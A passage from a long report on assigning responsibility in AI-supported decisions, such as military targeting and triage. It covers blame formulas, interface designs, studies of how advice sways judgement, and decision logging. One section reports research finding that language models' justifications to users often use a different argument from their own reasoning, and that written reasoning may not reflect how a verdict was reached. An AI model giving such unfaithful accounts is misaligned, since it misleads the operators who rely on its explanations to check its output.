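| Banzhaf index | The agent's average added improvement over all subsets of the others | 1/2 | 1.5 |
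| Average participation | An equal split of what each subset could have improved, averaged over subsets | About 0.19 | About 0.57 |

Two of the rules assign no blame to anyone, so a group could use them to escape blame by adding a redundant approval. The Banzhaf index assigns blame that adds up to more than the total harm.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can always meet four conditions together: distribute exactly the whole gap, treat equal contributors equally, give nothing to agents who make no difference, and never increase an agent's blame for performing better. Shapley values fail the last condition. In one simulation, an agent moved across a grid of hazards while an overseer could override its moves for a small penalty. The overseer planned its interventions using an estimate of the other agent's reliability. It should have received the least blame when that estimate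 was correct, but under the Shapley and Banzhaf rules it didn't. Operators who supervise software are in a similar position, and under such a rule they could receive less blame if they misjudge the software's reliability.

Triantafyllou and colleagues invented a compromise called average participation, which has a weaker version of the missing property but leaves some blame unassigned. They also tested what happens when investigators are unsure how the agents behave. Calculating Shapley values from a best guess typically gave someone too much blame. A cautious version never blamed anyone too much, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew. They conclude that there is "no single best choice".

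### Decisions that follow one another

When people act in sequence, a backup plan can lower an agent's degree of responsibility. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would have done it later if the first chance had passed. Saving the victim takes two changes to the assassin's actions, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the assassin a responsibility of 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin without a backup plan. An officer who would have resubmitted any rejected target could benefit in the same way. The paper proposes not counting changes to the agent's own later acts, which gives both assassins 1.

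The paper also disputes Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. For example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Under the definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes such reactions into account. In simulated card games, correcting for faults of this kind changed the agents' responsibility scores by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the rule for assigning responsibility. Calculating the scores also becomes slow as the number of decisions grows, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou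 and Radanovic, 2023) introduces a search method for finding the causes.

On a stricter view, people are responsible only if they could have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies this view to an American prisoner on death row who needs the support of both a clemency board and the governor to be spared. Neither supports him, and he turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible, whichever decides first. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

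On this view, nobody is responsible for the clinic strike either. Requiring three approvals would make all three participants responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion, and it can lead each participant to blame the others. A commander might prefer to require approval from the adviser and one other participant. If all three then approved, only the adviser could have guaranteed that no strike took place. But the adviser is the one who had no way of knowing about the clinic, so a rule that makes one person clearly responsible is useful only if that person also gets the information.

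Chance complicates the calculation further. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, one would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the other with a probability of 0.6. The probability of a crash would then have been 0.12, so braking would have lowered it by 0.88. Shapley values divide this 0.88 between the cars, giving 0.64 to the one with the better chance of stopping and 0.24 to the other. This fits the idea that blame for an accident depends on the ability to prevent it, though Mu and Najib don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

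People investigating an AI-supported decision may also want to know how one choice led to the result. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient with sepsis and fail. At one point the clinician followed the assistant's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect came from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the rest came from changes in the patient's condition. In a real hospital, nobody could calculate these figures from the patient's records alone, because several causal models can fit the same observations but give different answers about what would have happened.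 The researchers had to add assumptions to choose among them.

### Alternatives, costs and intentions

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their definitions of responsibility and blame. They accept that, in this sense, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But judging whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

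Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, try to fill both gaps. Their degree of blameworthiness compares what the agent did with each alternative:

(drop in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The agent's score is the highest result over all the alternatives. The cost matters because we don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person. A larger *N* gives the cost less weight.

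If the other two were certain to approve the target, the analyst's rejection would have changed nothing, so that comparison gives a score of 0. But the analyst could also have asked for a newer picture. Suppose that a request would have held up the strike until the picture arrived and revealed the clinic, that the delay would have cost 2 units, and that *N* is 10. With the 40% estimate, the score is 0.40 × 8/10 = 0.32. With the 5% estimate, it is 0.04. The analyst can truthfully say that one rejection would have changed nothing, but that doesn't excuse the failure to ask for a newer picture.

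The weak point is *N*, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the discount for cost is somewhat subjective. If *N* were 4, the score would fall from 0.32 to 0.20. The score also works poorly for groups. If every fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, each expects that holding back would make hardly any difference, so all of them score low even though together they could have saved the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the group as one agent and dividing the result among its members, perhaps with Chockler and Halpern's measures, but leave the details to further research.

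They define intention by asking what the agent would have done if the act had no effect on the outcome. A man who plants a bomb to kill his cousin intends to kill him, because he would not plant it if it couldn't affect the cousin. He does not intend to kill the woman having lunch with the cousin, because he would plant it whether or not it affected her. By the same test, the analyst intended to destroy a military site but not to hit a clinic. The company chairman who didn't care about harming the environment didn't intend the harm either, although most people in that experiment said he did.

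Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent wanted and which alternatives to compare. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was unemployment, he intended both results. If it was an equally well-paid job that everyone expected him to take, he intended only to impress her. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of agency and intention for autonomous systems that have caused unintended harm. For a decision support system, the relevant intentions are those of its users.

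### Choosing the model

Every result so far depends on which variables the model includes. Chockler and Halpern show this with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy's responsibility rises to 1 and Billy's is 0. Suzy's falls back to 1/2 if we rule out the possibility that Billy, who never misses, could have missed.

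The clinic model leaves out whoever supplied the old imagery, so that person's responsibility must be 0. Suppose we add the supplier and assume that new imagery would have prevented the flag. With independent votes, the supplier's responsibility is 1/2 and nobody else's changes. If the analyst copies the system, the supplier's responsibility is 1. With Shapley values and independent votes, the supplier instead takes half of the system's 1/3, leaving each with 1/6. An armed force could therefore make its software look less important by adding more of the people behind it to the model. An inquiry should settle who contributed before it calculates anything, and should repeat the calculation with other reasonable models.

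*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that also considers what is normal. This brings the definition closer to everyday judgement, but someone then has to decide what was normal in a unit that may have been cutting corners for months.

Duty is harder to include in these calculations. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2021 paper, a driver ignores a stop sign and crashes into another car. The first driver could not have avoided the crash, but the second would probably have escaped it by speeding. A method that considers only outcomes therefore gives more blame to the second driver, who obeyed the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues recommend using such methods alongside an assessment of rules and duties.

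The calculation also can't settle whether it was reasonable to ask someone to refuse when they were under orders or threat. If a commander had ordered the analyst to approve every flag, the model could still list rejection as an option, and the formula would treat the analyst as free to choose it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer for someone who acts with a gun to their head likewise depends on whether the modeller counts refusal as a possible action.

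In the clinic case, the difference between the analyst's 0.20 and the adviser's 0.025 comes entirely from the analyst's duty to check the date. Someone has to establish that duty from the unit's rules before the formula can produce either number.

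## Helping the operator reason morally before deciding

The analyst in the clinic example had a duty to check the date of the picture, and an inquiry can blame the analyst for neglecting it. A better screen might have prompted the check while there was still time to call off the strike. To weigh a recommendation morally, a person has to ask whether acting on it would be right, as well as whether the system has its facts straight. The interface should therefore show:

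- the rule that applies, which here means the unit's requirement for recent imagery and the legal protection of clinics
- the values at stake, such as the military benefit of destroying the site now and the lives of whoever is inside if the flag is wrong
- the options that the recommendation passes over, such as asking for a newer picture, and what each would cost
- the uncertainty, including how old the picture is and how often the system errs on pictures of that age
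- the considerations against the recommendation

Reasons against a strike can remain even when nothing is uncertain. If a family is known to live next door, their presence counts against the strike, however sure everyone is about the target.

### Three designs

Most decision support systems recommend one option and give reasons for it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend". In the clinic example, the system would report that the building is probably a military site because the picture shows vehicle traffic near a base. This is quick to read, but the analyst starts from the system's conclusion and has to think of objections without help.

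Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system doesn't have to recommend anything. It can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the operator chooses which hypothesis to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. The analyst might start with "military site" and see that the vehicles and the base support it while the age of the picture counts against it, then do the same for "civilian building".

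*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a system of this kind based on a measure called weight of evidence. The weight that evidence *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is usually defined as

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added. In the earlier calculation of blame, learning the picture's age raised the analyst's estimate of the probability of a clinic from 5% to 40%. If the only other possibility was a military site, the odds of a military site fell from 19 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, a factor of nearly 13. With natural logarithms, the picture's age has a weight of about −2.5 for "military site".

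In two experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this system than with a recommendation and an explanation. They were less likely to follow the system when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. They also focused more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge. That could be a drawback in the clinic case, where an experienced analyst might know that buildings in the area often change use.

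Accuracy can also hide a difference that matters morally. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) assigned 290 people to five conditions, including a plain recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, and evidence without a recommendation. They had to judge whether a theme was present. The study measured how well people could tell the two kinds of case apart, and separately how ready they were to say yes. The second measure is

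c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where *H* is the share of real themes that a person detects, *F* is the share of false alarms, and Z converts each share into standard deviations. As the title indicates, people can perform equally well under different designs and still lean in different directions.

Suppose one analyst approves 84% of real military sites and 16% of civilian buildings, while another approves 98% of the military sites and 50% of the civilian buildings. Both are about equally good at telling the buildings apart, since Z(H) − Z(F) is about 2 for each. But *c* is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second, who would approve about three times as many civilian buildings. Anyone comparing interfaces for targeting should report missed military sites and approved civilian buildings separately.

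A system can also cite explicit policies. When a user asks Merhout and Inclezan's nurse-scheduling program why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off, it cites the policy that gives her Saturdays off.

The program can be less reliable when the alternatives are harder to search. In one example, a user asks why Howard didn't get the day shift on 8 February. The program forces him into that shift but can't finish searching for the best schedule within its five-second limit, so it uses the latest one it has found. In that schedule, Yanni has to work a night shift that she doesn't want. The explanation states that all possible schedules would violate policies, which an unfinished search can't establish. A note adds that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that some might violate none. An operator could conclude that there was no acceptable alternative when the program had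 only failed to find one.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one clear on first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard's. The researchers asked about understanding, so the results don't show whether people could use the explanations to challenge a bad schedule.

In the clinic case, a policy against approving targets from old pictures would have given the analyst a clear reason to stop. But the adviser would have had no warning about the incomplete list of protected sites unless someone had thought to write a policy about it.

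| What the operator needs | Recommendation with reasons | Evidence for and against | Cited policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | Only if the designer adds it | Only if the designer adds it | Yes, if someone has written it down |
| Values traded off | Usually hidden in the score | Partly, but the operator has to weigh them | Partly, through priorities and penalties |
| Options rejected | Only if the explanation compares options | Yes, if the system includes them | Yes, when the operator asks about one |
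| Uncertainty | Often a single confidence figure | Yes, for each piece of evidence | Not unless a policy refers to it |
| Considerations against | Often missing | Yes | Only breaches of policy |

A combination would suit the clinic case best. The screen could show evidence on both sides, cite the rule on recent imagery and include a button to request a newer picture. If the commander also wants a recommendation, the analyst should record a first judgement before seeing it.

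### Who decides, and who reads the explanations

An interface can display everything in the table and still fail because nobody has time to read it. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied this problem in a simulated pandemic. Health professionals had to send patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The study compared three ways of dividing the work:

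- An adviser recommended care for each patient, and the person made every decision.
- An allocator kept the routine cases and passed the morally difficult ones to the person, who could change the allocation.
- An autonomous agent decided every case using values that the person had stated beforehand, and the person could watch but not intervene.

Depending on the design, the software showed up to three kinds of explanation: its level of confidence, the features that mattered, and the reason it ranked one option above another.

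The allocator and the autonomous agent gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild symptoms. They then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of age, profession, gender and family situation, if the professional had chosen to give priority on that ground. Patients who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care, and those who scored at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 went to the ward. A severely ill patient who lost points on all four grounds would therefore score 2 and go to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms who gained points on all four would score 3 and go to intensive care. This might surprise a professional who had answered four separate questions about priorities, so an interface should show such consequences before anyone approves the values.

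Seven health professionals took part in sessions of about two hours. Each treated 16 patients alone and then worked with the adviser, the allocator and the autonomous agent, in that order. One of them could not use the allocator because of a technical problem. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires and gave interviews about control, responsibility and the explanations.

Most of the professionals preferred the adviser because they made every decision themselves. But when its advice differed from their own view, many changed their minds. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from ten non-experts who had sorted the patients without any limit on beds. Telling the professionals this would probably have helped them more than a list of important features.

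The participants hardly used the explanations, mainly because of time pressure, although they called them useful afterwards. On average, they rated the adviser's explanations 3.38 out of 5 for usefulness. They usually requested an explanation because they disagreed with the software. One participant said that, with the autonomous agent, reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

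People also felt less responsible for the patients' well-being when they shared the decisions with the allocator, rating their responsibility 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.58 with the adviser. They did not feel responsible for what the autonomous agent decided, even though it applied values they had given it. Several also struggled to supervise the allocator because its decisions used up beds they needed for their own patients.

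With seven participants and a fixed order, the study can't show that the designs caused these differences. Participants may have been tired by the last round, or better at the task. Van der Waa and colleagues present the work as exploratory. They distinguish feeling in control from actually complying with ethical guidelines and one's own moral values, and they explored only the feeling in this experiment.

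An operator's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, can be misleading. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews research on this feeling. In a flight simulator, people felt less agency as automation increased. But in a difficult computer game, people felt more agency when the software secretly helped by ignoring their wrong commands. People also feel more agency when they have more actions to choose from. Showing alternatives could therefore make an operator feel more responsible, but only real alternatives would give the operator more control. For example, a button that requests a newer picture gives the operator no more control over a strike if the picture always arrives after it.

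People sometimes read supporting material when they have it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three of 208 opened neither. Some said they could spot errors in the system's logic when its explanation conflicted with the documents. The participants were checking claims rather than rationing beds while patients deteriorated, so the results don't carry over directly. But they suggest giving the analyst the picture itself, with its date, alongside any explanation of the flag.

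### How easily advice changes moral judgements

The professionals in the triage study were dealing partly with medical facts, and it can be sensible to defer on those. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a choice where the facts were fixed and only the values were in dispute. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

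The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians and none of the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and none of the civilians, with about four million. The three compromises in between let the researchers detect smaller changes than a yes-or-no question would.

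Each cadet chose an option without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and the cadet chose again and explained why. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a third choice.

| Adviser | Cadets | Shifted after the first advice | Of these, shifted again after the opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot | 41 | 20 | 18 |
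| Total | 62 | 30 | 28 |

The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the person did. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice at first, 16 eventually returned to their original one. Across the whole group, 19 cadets' final choices protected civilians more than their original choices had, and only one cadet's protected civilians less.

The cadets' reasons changed along with their choices. In the robot group, the share who appealed to total deaths or the success of the mission fell from 49% after the first advice to 22% after the second, while the share who appealed to protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Hardly anyone said they were following the assistant, and one cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." So a box where operators enter their reasons won't necessarily show how much the advice influenced them. The researchers could measure the shifts only because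 they had recorded each cadet's choice beforehand.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked repeatedly. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order, and the second favoured protecting civilians, as the cadets' first choices tended to. The large shift back could therefore reflect the new advice, the cadets' own values or both. The human group had only 21 cadets, so the similar results don't prove that robots and people are equally persuasive. Choosing among millions of imaginary deaths is also very different from approving one building, particularly for cadets with an average age of 19.

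Giving reasons may not make people more critical of moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Of those shown a ChatGPT argument for pushing, 70% said pushing was right, compared with 27% of those shown an argument against it. The results were much the same when the advice came without an argument. If people give similar weight to advice with and without reasons, adding a paragraph of justification to each recommendation may achieve very little.

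Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time and prompting people to reflect. This fits the design that shows evidence on both sides, since neither side is then presented last. But their experiment only presented advice in sequence, so it didn't test simultaneous presentation.

### Questioning the system's arguments

Operators could also question a system's argument, as they would a colleague's. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well language models handle such questioning. They used a theory that sorts everyday arguments into types and lists critical questions for each. For an argument from consequences, for example, one question is how likely those consequences are.

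Nine models judged 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. An AI judge separately classified the argument in each model's reasoning before its verdict and the argument in the model's justification to users. The model then answered the critical questions about each argument. Two AI judges scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People settled the cases where the judges disagreed about whether an answer had failed.

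The models' answers were generally relevant and reasonable. About 18% of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion, and two models accounted for most of the failures. The models rarely contradicted themselves. More often, they hedged until the original claim no longer had enough support. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish evasive hedging from a sensible concession. An operator would want the system to concede that the picture might be out of date, even if that weakened its case for a strike.

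All eight models with readable reasoning defended that reasoning better than they defended the justification they gave to users. The differences were small, averaging less than 0.04 on each criterion on a 0-to-1 scale. The comparison also favoured the reasoning, because models could see both texts when defending it but only the justification when defending the justification.

For every model, the justification used a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, which is more worrying for operators. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. An analyst could therefore read that a strike would save lives when the model had mainly relied on a rule or another value, and then look for flaws in the wrong argument.

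The critical questions could still be useful on the analyst's screen. If the system's argument is that a strike will prevent attacks, the analyst could ask how likely the attacks are, what else the strike might cause and whether waiting would prevent them too. The study involved no operators, so it does not show whether they would ask such questions or make better decisions as a result.

### Whether a machine can have reasons

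Designers of these interfaces need to decide whether to describe the output as the system's reasons. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well.

In a 2026 paper that Henselmans and colleagues discuss, Haas and co-authors describe an obstacle they call the facsimile problem. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind its moral verdict resembles the reasoning it writes out. The model may produce a sensible argument about civilian lives without having weighed them in any recognisable way. Haas and co-authors recommend testing models with challenges designed to expose this.

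Henselmans and colleagues think their results count against the strongest version of the worry, which is that a mere imitation of reasoning would collapse under critical questions. That seems too generous to the models, because a system that has learned from a vast number of human arguments may also have learned how people answer the standard objections. Henselmans and colleagues also cite evidence that leading AI systems are more persuasive than expert human debaters, and that models which can defend a verdict may not hold it consistently.

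The disagreement is partly about what having a reason requires. Some software may have reasons if a consideration only needs to reliably guide what a system does. But if the system must also understand why the consideration matters, or be answerable for acting on it, good performance isn't enough to show that it has a reason.

An analyst can often act without settling whether the software has reasons of its own. For example, the age of a picture is a good reason to wait either way. But the analyst may also want to know whether the system has already taken the age into account. Baum and colleagues' argument for reason explanations depends on operators comparing their own reasons with the system's, and an unfaithful explanation would make that comparison unreliable. The interface should therefore label considerations as things for the operator to check, and separately mark those that tests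 have shown to affect the output.

### What models of moral choice miss

A system that weighs values needs some model of how people weigh them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients mattered, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices.

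Many existing models multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results, much like the triage score in the TNO study. Half of the people in the kidney study treated at least some of the facts in a more complicated way. One cared whether a patient had children but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering either way. Others counted children only if they were young, or considered time on the waiting list only when the patients were otherwise similar.

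Two people could also use the same fact for different reasons. Some treated a history of smoking or drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought patients who had ignored warnings were partly responsible for their illness. A patient's recovery from addiction might ease the first concern but not the second. A screen that lists "smoking" with a negative weight doesn't show which concern the weight represents.

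Four participants changed their minds about what mattered. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, but later used it as a sign of quality of life. Six were uncertain about their judgements, and some said that more information might change them. A model trained only on people's final choices would not capture these changes or doubts. An operator may discover what matters only while thinking about the case, so the interface should let operators revise their priorities and say that they are unsure.

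Written rules can represent thresholds and exceptions better than fixed weights. But Keswani and colleagues point out that covering every situation might take an unworkable number of rules, and the rules would have to differ from person to person. They suggest combining rules with weights, and adding discussions to the surveys that researchers normally use to collect moral preferences.

The participants were not clinicians, and their answers did not affect who received a kidney. Their explanations may also differ from what drove their choices. Most of the group thought AI could help, but 17 of the 20 wanted people to use it cautiously, and many recommended human oversight. One participant, however, wanted to follow the computer's answer to avoid guilt or regret. Real operators could feel the same temptation, and an operator who uses the system to escape the burden of deciding provides little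 oversight.

### Signs that operators have stopped deciding

Managers can look for three warning signs while a system is in use. The first is approval within seconds. If it takes a minute to read the evidence and open the picture, an analyst who approves a target in four seconds hasn't done both. But speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, because some cases are easy. In the kidney study, people decided quickly when every fact they cared about favoured the same patient. Managers should compare approval times for easy and difficult cases. If both take four seconds, the difficult cases aren't getting the attention they need.

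Copied justifications are another bad sign. An analyst who pastes in "vehicle traffic near a base" has recorded the system's reason and perhaps none of their own. Requiring original wording won't solve this, since the cadets explained themselves in their own words and still shifted their judgements toward the advice. A better test is to compare the operator's first judgement with the final one and ask what new fact or argument justified any change. Operators who keep changing their minds without being able to name one are probably deferring to the system.

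The easiest sign to check is a record with no disagreements. Suppose tests show that the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a competent analyst should catch half of these errors and so disagree in about 5% of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Such a record would therefore be strong evidence that the analyst was catching fewer errors than expected. The cause might be inattention, a screen that hides the relevant facts, or a commander who punishes people for slowing things down.

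A quota for disagreement would only encourage analysts to reject targets at random. The commander should first find out whether analysts have the time, information and authority to reject a target. If ten minutes isn't enough to examine a flag properly, the unit has to process fewer flags or assign more analysts.

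## Keeping records that let investigators trace responsibility

A commander can notice hasty approvals, copied justifications or a lack of disagreement only if someone has stored the evidence. If a strike goes wrong, an inquiry needs that evidence too, along with facts that the people using the system would not have looked up. A decision record holds what the system showed, what people did with it and under whose authority. Ordinary software logs contain only part of this, because programmers keep them mainly to find bugs.

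### What to record

| Entry | What to store for the clinic strike | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data versions | The exact model, its settings and the picture it analysed | Whether the system would have flagged the building without the vehicles |
| Age of sources | The date of the picture and of the last update to the list of protected sites | Whether the analyst and the adviser relied on old information |
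| What the screen showed | An image of the display at the moment of each approval | That the analyst saw a flag without a date |
| Time spent | When each person opened the file, opened the picture and approved | How much of the ten minutes each person used |
| Overrides | Each person's first and final judgement, and their past rejections | Whether the analyst usually copied the system |
| Authority | Who could approve, reject or delay a strike | Whether the analyst could really have insisted on a newer picture |
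| Skipped checks | Every required check, with the name of whoever did it or waived it | That nobody checked the date |
| Thresholds and staffing | Who chose the 0.6 threshold, the two-approval rule, the time limit and the number of analysts | Which people shaped the decision without voting on the strike |

A log of events records only what happens, so it will have no entry if the analyst never checks the date. To capture such omissions, the system has to open an entry for each required check at the start of the case. If an entry is still blank when the case is approved, someone skipped that check.

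If a log shows only that the software issued a warning about old imagery, investigators can't tell whether the warning appeared on the screen, who was looking at the screen, or whether that person read the warning or clicked it away. They need these details to assign blame, because an analyst who never saw the warning has an excuse that one who dismissed it lacks.

Operators should record their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, and the system should lock those entries so that nobody can add arguments later.

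An investigator needs the original model to rerun the flag. If the unit rents the model from a supplier, the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions. The record should still include the original output, because some models give different answers to the same input.

The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect. Software logs clicks automatically, but it doesn't log decisions people make outside it, such as choosing a threshold in a meeting or cutting a team by email, often months before anything goes wrong. One solution is to label each policy with a version number and the name of whoever approved it, and to store with each case the versions in force at the time.

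### Flight recorders for software

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a device that records all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, which checks planned actions against ethical rules. An investigator could follow these states up to the moment of an accident to discover why the robot made the wrong decision.

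Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard. Their recorder can be a separate device or part of the robot's software. It stores sensor and motor data along with the control decisions, and covers near misses as well as accidents. Near misses matter for decision support too, because an analyst who catches an outdated picture in time has found, before anyone is killed, the same weakness that led to the clinic strike.

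Recorded data alone may not explain an accident. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators. They interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their testimony with data from the black box to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A staged accident can help develop the procedure, but it can't show how well the procedure works when witnesses fear for their jobs.

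In a decision support system, the black box also has to include the operator's screen and the operator's responses.

Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard that lets a team specify and test how transparent an autonomous system is. It covers both robots and software that recommends diagnoses or loans. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

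For users, level 1 requires a manual that explains the system's general principles, and level 2 requires interactive training. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains its behavior continuously and adapts to the user's needs. For investigators, the levels depend largely on what the system records.

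A team can choose a different level for each audience. Level 2 might suit an analyst who has only seconds to decide, while investigators of the same system need a much higher level. But the levels describe the product, so a system could reach level 5 for every audience without anyone recording who halved the number of analysts.

### Who may read the record, and for what purpose

An armed force can't publish a record that reveals what its satellites can see or who its informants are. But it can give the full record to inspectors with security clearance, and publish whether it used AI, how old the data was and which checks its staff skipped. In a partial precedent, the US military publicly declared its use of computer vision in particular strikes and later admitted one civilian casualty from them, according to Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war. Airwars identified the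 victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Without the earlier declaration, outsiders might never have connected his death with AI.

Privacy is a greater concern in hospitals and banks, where the record contains details about patients and customers. Any decision record also shows what operators did minute by minute. An organisation can store names separately, log everyone who opens the record, and delete the record once the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed. It should avoid ranking staff by how long they spend on each case, since they could leave a picture open without looking at it.

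Storage space is rarely a good reason to record less. If a unit handles 1,000 flags a day and saves two one-megabyte screen images for each, it needs two gigabytes a day, or about 730 a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Satellite pictures are much larger, but many flags may come from the same picture, so the unit can store the picture once and refer to it in each record.

Whoever is at fault may also want to change the record. The unit can help protect it by giving each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters the date of the picture, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. A person who controls the whole record could recalculate every fingerprint, so the unit should send the latest one to an outside body every day.

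The most serious risk is that recording operators' actions in more detail than their managers' decisions makes blame less fair. Suppose an inquiry knows to the second when the analyst clicked "approve", but has only vague recollections of how the commander chose the time limit. The analyst's failure will be much easier to prove than the commander's, and the analyst will become a moral crumple zone even though the evidence is accurate. Operators who expect to be blamed this way may also stop writing down their doubts. A unit that can't yet record its managers' decisions as thoroughly as its operators' actions should at least list what is missing, so that an inquiry doesn't treat the gaps as a sign of the managers' innocence.

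Aviation deals with part of this problem by investigating the causes of an accident separately from who is to blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a case study in responsible robotics, cites Elish's work on moral crumple zones and the international rules on air accidents, under which the sole purpose of a safety investigation is prevention. An armed force could likewise have one team look for causes and another consider discipline. Both would need the decision record, but the force could promise that statements people volunteer to the first team won't go to the second. A drawback is that bereaved families may want the information in those statements.

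### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. It had once been part of the complex, but satellite images reviewed by the broadcaster NPR show that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

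The number of dead is still uncertain. Iranian officials first gave a total of 168. In April, the local prosecutor lowered it to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), an incident report last updated in October, identifies at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths. Some news reports, citing Iranian state media, give 168 children and 14 adults. The figure of 168 children is probably the early total for all victims, since OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) uses 168 for pupils, teachers and others together.

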